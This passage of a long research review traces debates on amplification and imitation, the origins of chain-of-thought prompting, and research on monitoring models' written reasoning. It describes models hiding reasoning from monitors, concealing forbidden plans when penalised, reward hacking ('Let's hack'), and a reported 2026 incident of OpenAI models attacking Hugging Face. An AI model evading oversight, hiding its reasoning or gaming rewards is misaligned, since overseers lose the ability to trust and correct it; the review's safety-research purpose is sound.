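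Yudkowsky picked the method because it has no everyday metaphor. A second derivative can be compared to acceleration, but he doubted that someone without calculus would ever think of a similar comparison for the method, or that it would let them use the method in an engineering design. The short-lived agents would either fail, in which case the system isn't competent, or succeed by running a program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer, in which case the system is a Chinese room again.

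Christiano wanted to run the experiment, though not with this example, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He expected amplification to manage tasks that seemed even harder to him, and asked Yudkowsky to explain more precisely what would fail. He said they disagreed about how far mental work can be split up, and hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. Ought's relay that autumn was roughly this sort of test, but its turns lasted only ten minutes, so it provided little evidence about what people could do with a day.

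Language models make part of the challenge easier, because every copy of a modern model has already learned from calculus textbooks and doesn't have to start from arithmetic. The harder part is acquiring a concept that nobody has written down yet. If that takes more written working than one copy can read, a group of copies would face the problem Yudkowsky described, however fluent each copy is.

### What AlphaGo could check

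Yudkowsky thought Christiano's comparison of amplification with AlphaGo left out the reason AlphaGo works. People understand tree search, its results can feed further searches, and the rules of Go define success exactly.

He contrasted it with a hypothetical network that plays Go by repeatedly updating its own internal state, and whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state after 100 rounds, starts the first network from there, and trains again on the state it reaches 200 rounds later. If running the first network longer improves its moves only up to a point, this process can't improve them past that point. Nothing outside the loop compares the moves with the results of games, so the network's own evaluation is the only measure of its play. He concluded that amplification works only to the extent that its workers would become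 very clever if they could think forever.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he believed people would eventually converge on good enough answers even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as he understood the plan, each worker could run for only a day, since month-long examples would be too expensive to collect, and the first workers would be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

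A tree of dull workers might also become more capable by running a powerful search for whatever the workers approve of. Yudkowsky expected such a search to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed completely, and said amplification works only if it can add ability without that kind of optimization.

The objection about AlphaGo is mainly about competence, and developers have since found a way around it in mathematics and programming. They train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a program can check, which gives training an outside standard much like a win at Go. The skill of these models therefore isn't good evidence for Christiano's belief that human judgment, split into small pieces, would converge. This training also makes the models somewhat less safe, because a check on the final answer rewards any reasoning that reaches it, including reasoning no overseer would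 endorse.

### The solver that also transmits

Yudkowsky's objection about outside checks applies to both readable and unreadable systems. It is easy to test whether a program solves Rubik's Cube, but hard to test whether someone wrote it to do only that. In his example, the program also sends mobile-phone signals by switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A careful team has to solve new basic problems before going ahead, while a careless team can just train on the easy test. He thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful project.

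Christiano wrote that training by reward selects only for X but may produce a system that is itself optimizing for Y, and the system's actions then serve both. One remedy he suggested was for a smarter overseer to judge the weaker system with some insight into how it thinks, for instance by having the system share weights with a second model that generates explanations. Developers could also look for the situations in which the system was most likely to behave badly, or find reasons to be confident that it wouldn't. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

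A system that reasons well in text still faces this problem, although the text may help. Getting a memory chip to act as a radio transmitter takes some reasoning. If the model has to do that reasoning in text, an overseer has a chance of finding it. If the model can do it within a single pass through the network, the text may mention only the cube. Christiano's first remedy requires access to the model's internals, so he wasn't relying on readable text alone either.

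### Copying a master

Exact imitation would avoid the problem, and Yudkowsky admired this idea more than anything else in the proposal. A perfect copy of a decent person has only that person's properties, so it would add no hidden transmitter. He called this a "genuinely different viewpoint" and said it was why Christiano's thinking still excited him. He thought squarely addressing even one difficulty of alignment was a large and unusual accomplishment, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use.

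Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation is harder than superior performance. It is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, which let him do in writing what he can't do in his head. A machine that could pass as human under unlimited questioning would need every human ability the questions might test, in addition to its own abilities, and would probably be smarter than anyone alive.

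The value of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy of Christiano that was known to be five IQ points duller and otherwise the same, but not one that had only passed inspection by people, because it could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and said his approach had never depended on it. He expected his imitators to make many mistakes, which amplification would have to cope with. He wanted a duller system to be less useful but no less safe. Yudkowsky doubted that this was possible. He thought an AI that could copy even a fairly dull person for a day, well enough for the copies to stay decent inside a strange bureaucracy, would already be clever enough to get things past its developers unnoticed.

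They had once discussed training a million different predictors and using real people's answers to weed out the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky estimated the cost. Suppose a tree sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor wants some chance of corrupting a billion of them. It has to take a millionth of its probability away from what people would really write. Each check against a real person then multiplies its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After n checks the odds are

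(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

Seven million checks bring this to about 1 in 1,100, and 14 million, the number he thought necessary, bring it to about 1 in 1.2 million. If each check requires a person to think for a day, 14 million checks would take about 38,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of checks for each bad predictor. By then he had become pessimistic about using large groups of predictors anyway, and preferred methods based on verification and transparency. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one was almost certainly too much.

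Language models bear most directly on the exchange's claims about imitation. They are inexact imitators that do useful work and mostly give sensible answers about what one ought to do, and developers built them without first building a superintelligence. One critic later wrote that this made Yudkowsky's view look much worse than it had in 2018. A defender answered that good behavior in a system too weak to be dangerous gives little reason to expect it in a stronger successor. The critic seems right about the order in which abilities arrived, but Yudkowsky's question about hidden properties remains open because nobody knows in what way the models' imitation is inexact.

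A later version of the argument is about text prediction. Someone may spend an hour writing a rap battle, but a model learning to predict the text has to guess each word without time to draft, which can take more skill than writing it did. A model that writes out its working before it answers has less need to guess this way, because it can spend time on a draft as the writer did.

At the end of the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky summarized his view that the scheme can't produce an aligned, powerful AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real. He thought other approaches faced them too, including MIRI's mathematical work, which seemed to him to put off the key problems.

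### Plans that nobody carries out

In their September 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky told Ngo that it made little difference who carried out a dangerous plan. Ngo then suggested a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that people could describe the real world to it as if it were hypothetical, and its plans would then be as dangerous as an agent's, even though nothing inside the planner had changed. He urged Ngo to look at what work a system does rather than how it does it.

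Ngo then asked whether training could make a system tend to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, perhaps by allowing it only short, general descriptions. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He added that he could easily write a program that prints a short plan telling Ngo to go and save the world, but that a useful plan is one people couldn't have found, and finding it requires understanding complicated things that they don't.

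That November, Rohin Shah took up the argument. He reasoned that if people carry out an AI's plans, a plan can cause extinction only when it is too complicated for them to see where it leads, and that this might keep them safe up to the level of AI they need. Yudkowsky complained that people sustain this sort of optimism by keeping it abstract. He asked them to picture megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and to consider who could check them.

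These arguments are about safety and take competence for granted, so they apply equally to a system that reasons in English. Still, most of Yudkowsky's examples are finished plans. In the case of the 1%, he added that the share would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought about killing its operators. An overseer could hope to catch that kind of thought in a written record, if the system writes it down, but the record wouldn't make the megabytes of instructions any easier to check.

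Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. If a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would have switched to that at once, but he knew of no such theorem. Ngo guessed that science seemed harder to make safe because people have to read and judge its results, and Yudkowsky said this was one factor.

He also explained why he didn't expect the first dangerous AI to look like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He said that it had learned a great many shallow patterns, and that nobody could make it search more deeply, as they could with MuZero. He expected the dangerous system to have a dial that people could turn up. Reasoning models have such a dial, because they can write for longer before they answer. Yudkowsky was talking about making networks like GPT-3 larger, and he expected someone to add another ingredient, so his prediction didn't plainly fail. But he gave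 no sign of expecting the extra search to run through text.

### Words as a trace

In June 2022, months after MIRI began a project to collect written thoughts for training language models, Yudkowsky made his most direct claim about written thought in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster: "Words only trace our real thoughts." He argued that most of what happens in a mind never reaches the page, so no dataset can contain it. A system trained entirely to imitate human words would lack those parts, and he thought it would be hard, and probably impossible, to make it powerful. He allowed one exception, for a system able to contain inner intelligences that figure out the people behind the words, but he argued that such a system would no longer really be thinking by imitation.

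The premise seems right about people. A grandmaster with one second to move can't say where the move came from. And when a person explains a sum afterwards, the explanation can be wrong without changing the answer. But when a language model writes down an intermediate result for its own use, it reads the result back in, and what it writes next can depend on it. The text is therefore an input to the model's next pass, even though it may leave out much of what happened in the previous one.

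Yudkowsky's prediction about competence covers only systems trained entirely on human words. Developers of reasoning models start with such training and then add reinforcement learning, so the success of these models doesn't directly contradict him. It does count against a broader reading of his prediction, that words are too poor a medium for powerful reasoning.

Other researchers disputed when his exception would begin to apply. One distinguished a system that plans because it imitates people who plan from one that imitates people because it has worked out how to. The language models of the time looked like the first kind, since it was easier to get them to plan by having them imitate a person who plans. Another researcher expected the second kind to appear before AI could do anything that required inferring facts about human brains from a wider understanding of the world, but couldn't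 turn this into a concrete milestone.

Several items on MIRI's list concern safety and would apply even if words were a good medium for thought. A system that understands its situation can choose what it shows people, including in its chain of thought. Yudkowsky also warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, it may learn to give up the plan or just to stop mentioning it.

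Yudkowsky also argued that people can't fully check a plan that relies on facts they don't know. One researcher answered that checking is usually easier than finding, and that developers could divide the checking into parts and have models write critiques to help. Yudkowsky replied that a more powerful search makes the checker's flaws worse. Someone else compared the problem to that of translators who correct machine translations and complain that they must retranslate the whole text to find the mistakes.

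The same person imagined "DocBot", an AI that tries to cure cancer. It would be valuable because it could have larger thoughts than people can, about biochemical pathways too complex for anyone to follow. If it could think only in ways people could read, it might not do much better than they do. On this view, readable steps would make a system safer mainly by making it weaker. When researchers began asking language models to write out their steps, the models' answers improved. But people could already solve most of the problems, so those early results couldn't show whether readable steps would be enough for DocBot's work.

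## Where did scratchpads and chain of thought come from?

More than a year before researchers published on scratchpads, people playing with GPT-3 found that it did better if it wrote out its working. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of sources on Gwern Branwen's website, includes several examples from 2020. Some come from a 4chan thread about AI Dungeon, a text adventure with a language model as narrator. In one, a player got the model to do arithmetic through an inner monologue, in a scenario built around a character from a visual novel. Another user reported that it helped to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. The earliest posts with an exact date are from 17 July 2020, about five weeks after OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside users.

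These were anecdotes, and the idea took a while to reach research papers. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples in a prompt often help a model locate a task it has already learned rather than teach it a new one. If so, a well-chosen sentence might work as well as examples. For example, they tried "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on a simple arithmetic problem, but they didn't measure how much it helped across different tasks.

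### Room for the working

A transformer with a fixed number of layers does a limited amount of computation in each pass, however hard the problem is. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, thought this was partly why the language models of the time could write short programs but couldn't predict their output. Instead of redesigning the network, as others had tried, they kept the existing design and let the model write intermediate text, called a scratchpad, before its answer.

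Some models were trained to add using sums worked out the way children do them at school. For 29 plus 57, the working showed that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8. Models trained this way on numbers of up to eight digits could also solve some sums with nine or ten digits, and larger models solved more. Models trained without the working failed completely on the longer sums.

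For computer programs, the scratchpad listed each line in the order the program would run it, with the values of the variables after each line. When the model was trained on only 374 programming tasks, it got 5% of the test tasks right using the scratchpad, compared with 10% by direct prediction. With far more training data, it got almost 27% right using the scratchpad.

The scratchpad's benefit seems to come from writing the steps while solving the problem, rather than from giving the model more to learn from in training. To test this, Nye and colleagues took a model that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never seen the written steps.

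The paper gives four advantages of the method, and three are about competence. The model can spend longer on harder problems, it can store and look up results, and small errors are less likely to build up because it has to commit to definite symbols. The fourth is that people can read the scratchpad, find common mistakes and improve its format. Nye and colleagues valued readable steps mainly as a way to debug the method. They also suggested that future work could use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers, with a larger reward for using less text. Apart from the preference for short text, this is close to how developers later trained reasoning models.

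### Eight examples, then one sentence

Two months later, another Google team got similar gains without any further training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) solved eight arithmetic problems in a few sentences each and put these solutions in the prompt before the question. One test question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model's answer was 27. When they included the steps, the model output the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and reached the correct answer, 9.

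In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues left out the examples too. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then asked it for a final answer based on what it had written.

| | What led the model to write steps | Test | Right without steps | Right with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Four worked examples | Calculating the values of polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
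| Wei and colleagues | Eight worked examples | GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima and colleagues | One sentence | MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems in words that take several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the models and tests differ. The gains also depended on the task and the size of the model. Wei and colleagues found that chains of thought helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and often did worse than when they answered directly. On a test of everyday knowledge, the sentence Kojima and colleagues used lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

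Wei and colleagues tested whether the words mattered, using LaMDA, a smaller Google model. It got 6.5% on GSM8K without writing out steps and 14.3% with them. When it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra passes through the network but nothing useful to read, it got 6.4%. When it gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, it got 6.1%. Writing only an equation did no better. The content of the text seems to have helped produce the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do. But the test doesn't show that the text records everything that affected the answer.

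Kojima and colleagues also compared different sentences. The one from Reynolds and McDonell scored 72.2%, almost as high as theirs, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as using no sentence.

Readability was again a minor motive. Wei and colleagues mentioned that a chain of thought offers a window into how the model might have reached its answer, but noted that nobody could yet fully describe the computation behind that answer. In an appendix, they contrasted their work with research on explanations, which mostly aims to make networks easier to interpret. They wanted to let models break problems into steps, and wrote that "interpretability is just a side effect."

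These early methods also did little of what the risk literature called search. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that neither scratchpads nor chains of thought keep several candidate solutions open at once. A later method, Tree of Thoughts, added this. A model can still compare options within a single chain, as in the delivery van example, but the early prompts mostly taught models to work through one line of calculation.

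### MIRI's annotated stories

MIRI had started on a similar idea by mid-2021, before the scratchpad paper appeared. It wanted to find out whether training a language model to produce visible thoughts would make the model easier to understand. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI, explained that the first attempt was private because the method might also make models more capable. MIRI's policy was to try such projects in-house first and make them public only if the benefit for alignment outweighed the likely boost to capabilities.

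The private work went too slowly. Other people were publishing related results, and MIRI expected any gain in capability to be fairly modest. On 29 November 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, with a $1.2 million budget to build a dataset.

In his dialogue with Ngo that September, Yudkowsky gave no sign of expecting an AI's extra search to run through text. But MIRI had already tried to collect written thoughts by then, and the secrecy makes the omission from a public discussion weaker evidence that he hadn't considered the idea.

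The dataset was to consist of stories in the style of AI Dungeon, in which a player types actions and a narrator describes what happens. Before each piece of narration, the author would write down the thoughts behind it, which the model's developers would see but the player would not. In MIRI's example, the player is a new student at a magical academy and hears a shout. The author writes in the thoughts that another student has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire, and that the player's roommate recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the narration that follows, the roommate tells the player that it sounded like a fire mage and hopes the academy isn't about to burn down.

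MIRI used different brackets for different kinds of thought. Plain text was for thoughts about events in the fictional world, parentheses were for thoughts about the story as a story, such as where its tension lay, and square brackets were for facts to remember later. Authors could also use braces for thoughts about their own thinking, such as noticing that the plot was stuck.

Each story would have about 1,000 steps, each averaging 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of narration. That is about 300,000 words, or two months of work for a skilled author. MIRI guessed that it would need around 100 stories, or 20 author-years of work. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten and $1 million for the next hundred.

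MIRI planned to train one mode of the model to predict the next thought from the story so far, and another to write the narration from the story and that thought. It hoped that an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict what would happen next, and that changing a thought would change the story in a controllable way. MIRI wasn't sure GPT-3 could use the data at all, but thought a later model might.

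Soares wrote that he didn't "have much hope in plans such as these", but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether AI systems could "factor their cognition through human-interpretable visible intermediates". He pointed out that many alignment proposals, including work by Christiano, Leike and Olah, relied on some form of human-interpretable thought. MIRI also hoped to find someone who could manage this project and perhaps others, because it considered its ability to carry out projects its main bottleneck.

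Readers questioned whether the thoughts would affect the story. One critic argued that a model might learn to predict an author's notes by one mechanism and the narration by another, in which case the notes would reveal nothing about how it wrote the story. The critic thought Ought's proposals were better in this respect, because a worker's written answer to a sub-question is part of how the system solves the problem.

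Someone replied that it depends on the order. If the thoughts come first, the model can use them when it writes the narration, but thoughts that come afterwards are just a rationalization. MIRI's format put most of the thoughts first, and the later result with LaMDA suggests that the order can matter a great deal. But a model can still ignore thoughts that come first. MIRI's plan to change a thought and see whether the story changed would have tested for this.

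The authors might also have invented their thoughts after deciding what to write. One reader suggested having one person write the thoughts and another write the next part of the story, with no other communication between them. Another proposed hiding the original thoughts, paying a second team to make up replacements, and checking whether judges could tell the two sets apart.

Several readers advised MIRI to start with something cheaper, such as shorter passages or notes on existing books. Wei and colleagues soon showed that a first test could use just eight examples, few enough to fit on a page. Large models had evidently learned enough from ordinary text to imitate written reasoning without millions of words of special data. But their result was about arithmetic, where it's easy to check whether the steps lead to the right answer. It gave little evidence about whether a model's notes on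 a story would explain its choices.

By January 2022 MIRI had accepted one partial story of 266 steps and owed its author $5,320. In March 2023 it withdrew the $20,000 prizes and offered $10 a step for new stories. On 31 May 2024 it updated the announcement to say it had shut the project down. None of its updates to the announcement mentions a model trained on the stories.

### Splitting up questions for machines

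Some work led more directly from safety research to language models. In 2021 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano and Leike trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had summarized the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the entire novel, so this was an early practical use of the idea behind amplification.

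EleutherAI, a collective of AI researchers, started from factored cognition and arrived at something very like chain-of-thought prompting. It gave GPT-3 ten worked examples of arithmetic with nested brackets, each simplified from the inside out until only one number was left. For instance, (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 became (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, and finally −30. On the simplest expressions, GPT-3 got 66% right this way and 15% when it answered directly. At the third level of nesting, it got 17% and 2%. Padding a direct answer with blank spaces didn't help, much as the dots didn't help LaMDA.

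EleutherAI also tested a branching version closer to Christiano's tree. GPT-3 had to work out the value of a function defined in terms of other functions. It listed the values it needed, found each one separately and combined them. At the first level it got 22% right, compared with 3% when it answered directly, but by the third level it got less than 1%. The branching and single-chain tasks differ, so these figures don't show that a tree is worse than a single chain.

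GPT-3 scored about 22% on harder mathematics problems with five possible answers, barely better than guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the written steps were still too large for the model to do each in a single pass. Ought had a similar difficulty in its trials with people, where simple enough sub-questions were often hard to find.

By 2022 Ought also had a practical argument for supervising the steps of a system's reasoning. Nobody can collect enough outcomes of long-range forecasts or policy decisions to train a system on them, but people may still be able to judge the system's reasoning. In early 2023 Ought published a method for improving a model's answers to science questions by finding the step that failed and splitting it into smaller steps.

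The two kinds of supervision were easier to compare in mathematics, where the answers were known. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, trained models on school problems with feedback on either the steps or the final answers. The models got about as many answers right either way, but feedback on the steps led to fewer mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers. In 2023 an OpenAI team including Leike found that a model trained on people's ratings of individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

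In Anthropic's test that year, question decomposition made written reasoning more faithful but lost some of the accuracy gained with an ordinary chain of thought. This is one reason developers who mainly want correct answers might prefer a single long chain.

### Written reasoning as a way to oversee models

Once chain-of-thought prompting worked, safety researchers began to propose relying on it. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham suggested that developers get models to reason in text and have overseers check the text for signs of danger. This works only if the model's answer actually depends on the text and the model doesn't hide messages to itself in it. Lanham later led work at Anthropic that tested the first condition.

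In March 2023 Fabien Roger argued that such oversight might work even on fairly powerful systems. A single pass through a transformer allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so a model that needs a long and complicated plan may have to write parts of it down. Nye and colleagues had treated this limit as a defect to overcome, but Roger saw that it could protect overseers, at least while writing in ordinary language remained the easiest way around it. He and Ryan Greenblatt then studied how to stop models from hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text.

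Some people concerned about AI risk had already expected complicated arrangements of language models. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, described "bureaucracies" of models working together. A reader who looked back at it in 2025 thought it had also anticipated reasoning models. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the forecast about right at the time. So the general direction didn't surprise everyone in those circles, though forecasting it is different from planning how to oversee the models.

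### How independent was the invention?

Neither the scratchpad paper (Nye and colleagues) nor the chain-of-thought paper (Wei and colleagues) cites any work on factored cognition or amplification, and Kojima and colleagues don't mention it when they discuss related research. All three papers drew on other work. Nye and colleagues built on attempts to make networks run programs and to vary how much computing time they get. Wei and colleagues traced their approach to a 2017 paper that trained a model to write out solutions to algebra problems in ordinary language.

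The two Google papers were closely connected. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both, and Wei and colleagues thanked four of his co-authors on the scratchpad paper for helpful discussions. They didn't need Ought's theory to get from one method to the other.

A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, since researchers also pick up ideas in conversation. One indirect link is that Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiments on InstructGPT, which Christiano and Leike helped develop. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. But Google's PaLM gained about as much from the same sentence, so the result didn't depend on InstructGPT.

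The evidence therefore favors the view that scratchpads and chain of thought were invented largely independently of safety research. The players of 2020 are probably the best evidence, because they found the basic trick within weeks, apparently without any theory. Once a language model was good enough, people were likely to try asking it to show its working. Safety researchers seem to deserve more credit for feedback on individual steps and for proposing to use written reasoning for oversight.

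The difference in motives affects what developers would have kept. Wei and colleagues tried dots as well as words, and words gave more correct answers. If the dots had done better, a team seeking correct answers would have had little reason to prefer the version people could read.

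## Do reasoning models plan in the text they write?

When Google researchers had a language model write dots instead of words, the extra passes through the network didn't help it. The transformer's design suggests why. Each token goes through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones. Information can therefore move up the stack or across to later tokens, but it returns to the bottom only when the model outputs a token and takes it back as input. A dot carries back nothing useful, but the next pass can build on a written result such as "3 + 6 = 9".

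### Counting the steps in one pass

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 joint appeal to preserve monitorability, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues concluded that any long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point. Their co-authors included Hubinger, Shah and Irving.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument quantitative. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Each step is a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because the network can add 512 pairs at once, then 256 pairs, and so on. The upper bound for the largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family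 is 11,662 steps.

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network holds for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling d adds only 240 steps and doubling the text adds 60, so a model can grow a great deal without being able to think much longer in silence. Doubling the number of layers does double the depth.

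*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve only a narrow class of problems if it answers without writing out intermediate steps. If it writes T steps first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), writing out steps adds little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the problem's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the length. For a problem 1,000 tokens long, that would mean about ten steps in the first case and about 1,000 in the second.

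Networks seem likely to struggle to do much planning in a single pass, which works like a shallow circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain.

The argument limits the length of a hidden chain of reasoning much more than the number of options the network can consider. One pass might compare thousands of options in parallel if judging each takes few steps, and the van's three loops would easily fit. The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't be used to work out how many steps a particular harmful plan needs. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

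### Why rewards for right answers produce long texts

Developers don't have to show a model what a long chain of thought should look like. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are right. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A simple reinforcement-learning algorithm makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If the model checked a result in both successful attempts, checking becomes more common. If longer chains produce more right answers, the chains get longer, even though the reward doesn't directly depend on length.

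The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Trying several strategies and keeping the one that works is search in the ordinary sense, and it happens at least partly in the text the models write.

Korbak and colleagues point out that this kind of training shapes the chain of thought, like the network's internal activity, only through its effect on the answer. The text can therefore contain things that training would discourage in an answer, and models that cheat at a task have written phrases such as "Let's hack". But the reward doesn't require the text to be complete, or even to be in English. The text is mostly readable because the model first learned from human writing, and extensive further training on outcomes could make it less readable.

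### How much of the work is in the text

To test how much models depend on the text they write, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any reasoning. It succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes, and the length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling every nine months. The model estimated the human times itself, so the figure is rough.

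A broader study, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning doubles about half as fast as the length of software tasks they can do with it. It attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two trends come from different kinds of task, but a gap this large is hard to explain if the text doesn't help models do the tasks.

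The text has also helped investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites a policy researcher who said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

Newer models can get some benefit from meaningless text, unlike the model that wrote dots in 2022. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT)*, Opus 4.5 had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when it was given filler, such as a row of counting numbers, before answering. The filler apparently gives the network room to do more work in parallel, none of which appears in the text. It can't carry results from one pass to the next, because the model doesn't choose it.

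Other tests check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a cue in a multiple-choice question and looked at cases where it influenced the model's answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of those cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's tests that year also found reasoning models using hints they didn't mention.

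How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness means little without the details of the test.

Omissions also occur when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

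These results show that the text is incomplete, but they don't refute the argument about serial steps. Using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so a network can do it within one pass. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model that *needs* to write out its reasoning from one that merely tends to, and hint tests mostly measure the tendency. A model that doesn't mention a hint might still be unable to make a long plan without writing it down. But a model that needs to write out some of its reasoning doesn't have to write out all of it. The text could contain the harmless part of a plan while the incriminating part is computed inside the network.

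Researchers have since tried to measure how much an overseer can learn from the text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by asking a second model to predict how the first would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing the first model's chain of thought. For the van, the second model might have to predict which loop the first would choose if the bridge never closed. If the written reasoning makes the prediction more accurate, it contains information about how the first model decides. To test monitorability, the researchers change something that alters the model's answer and check whether a monitor can detect the influence from the text alone.

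Comparing companies is still difficult. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI test for faithfulness differently.

### Planning inside the network

Models also plan a little without writing anything. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that Claude picks out possible rhymes before it starts the line that will end with one. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this sort of planning with a new tool, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

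Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how strongly a pattern of activity inside the network tends to make the model output a given word, now or later. They averaged this estimate over 1,000 texts to separate words the model is ready to use from words that fit only one passage. The lens gives a short list of unspoken words for each point in the computation. The researchers can also swap one of these words for another inside the network and see what changes.

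In one test, the model had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote a line ending in "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned last word had also affected the word before it.

The rhyme experiments show that a target guides earlier choices, and the 2025 work suggests that the network has several candidates available. But these results don't show that the network scores those candidates against an internal objective, which the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires.

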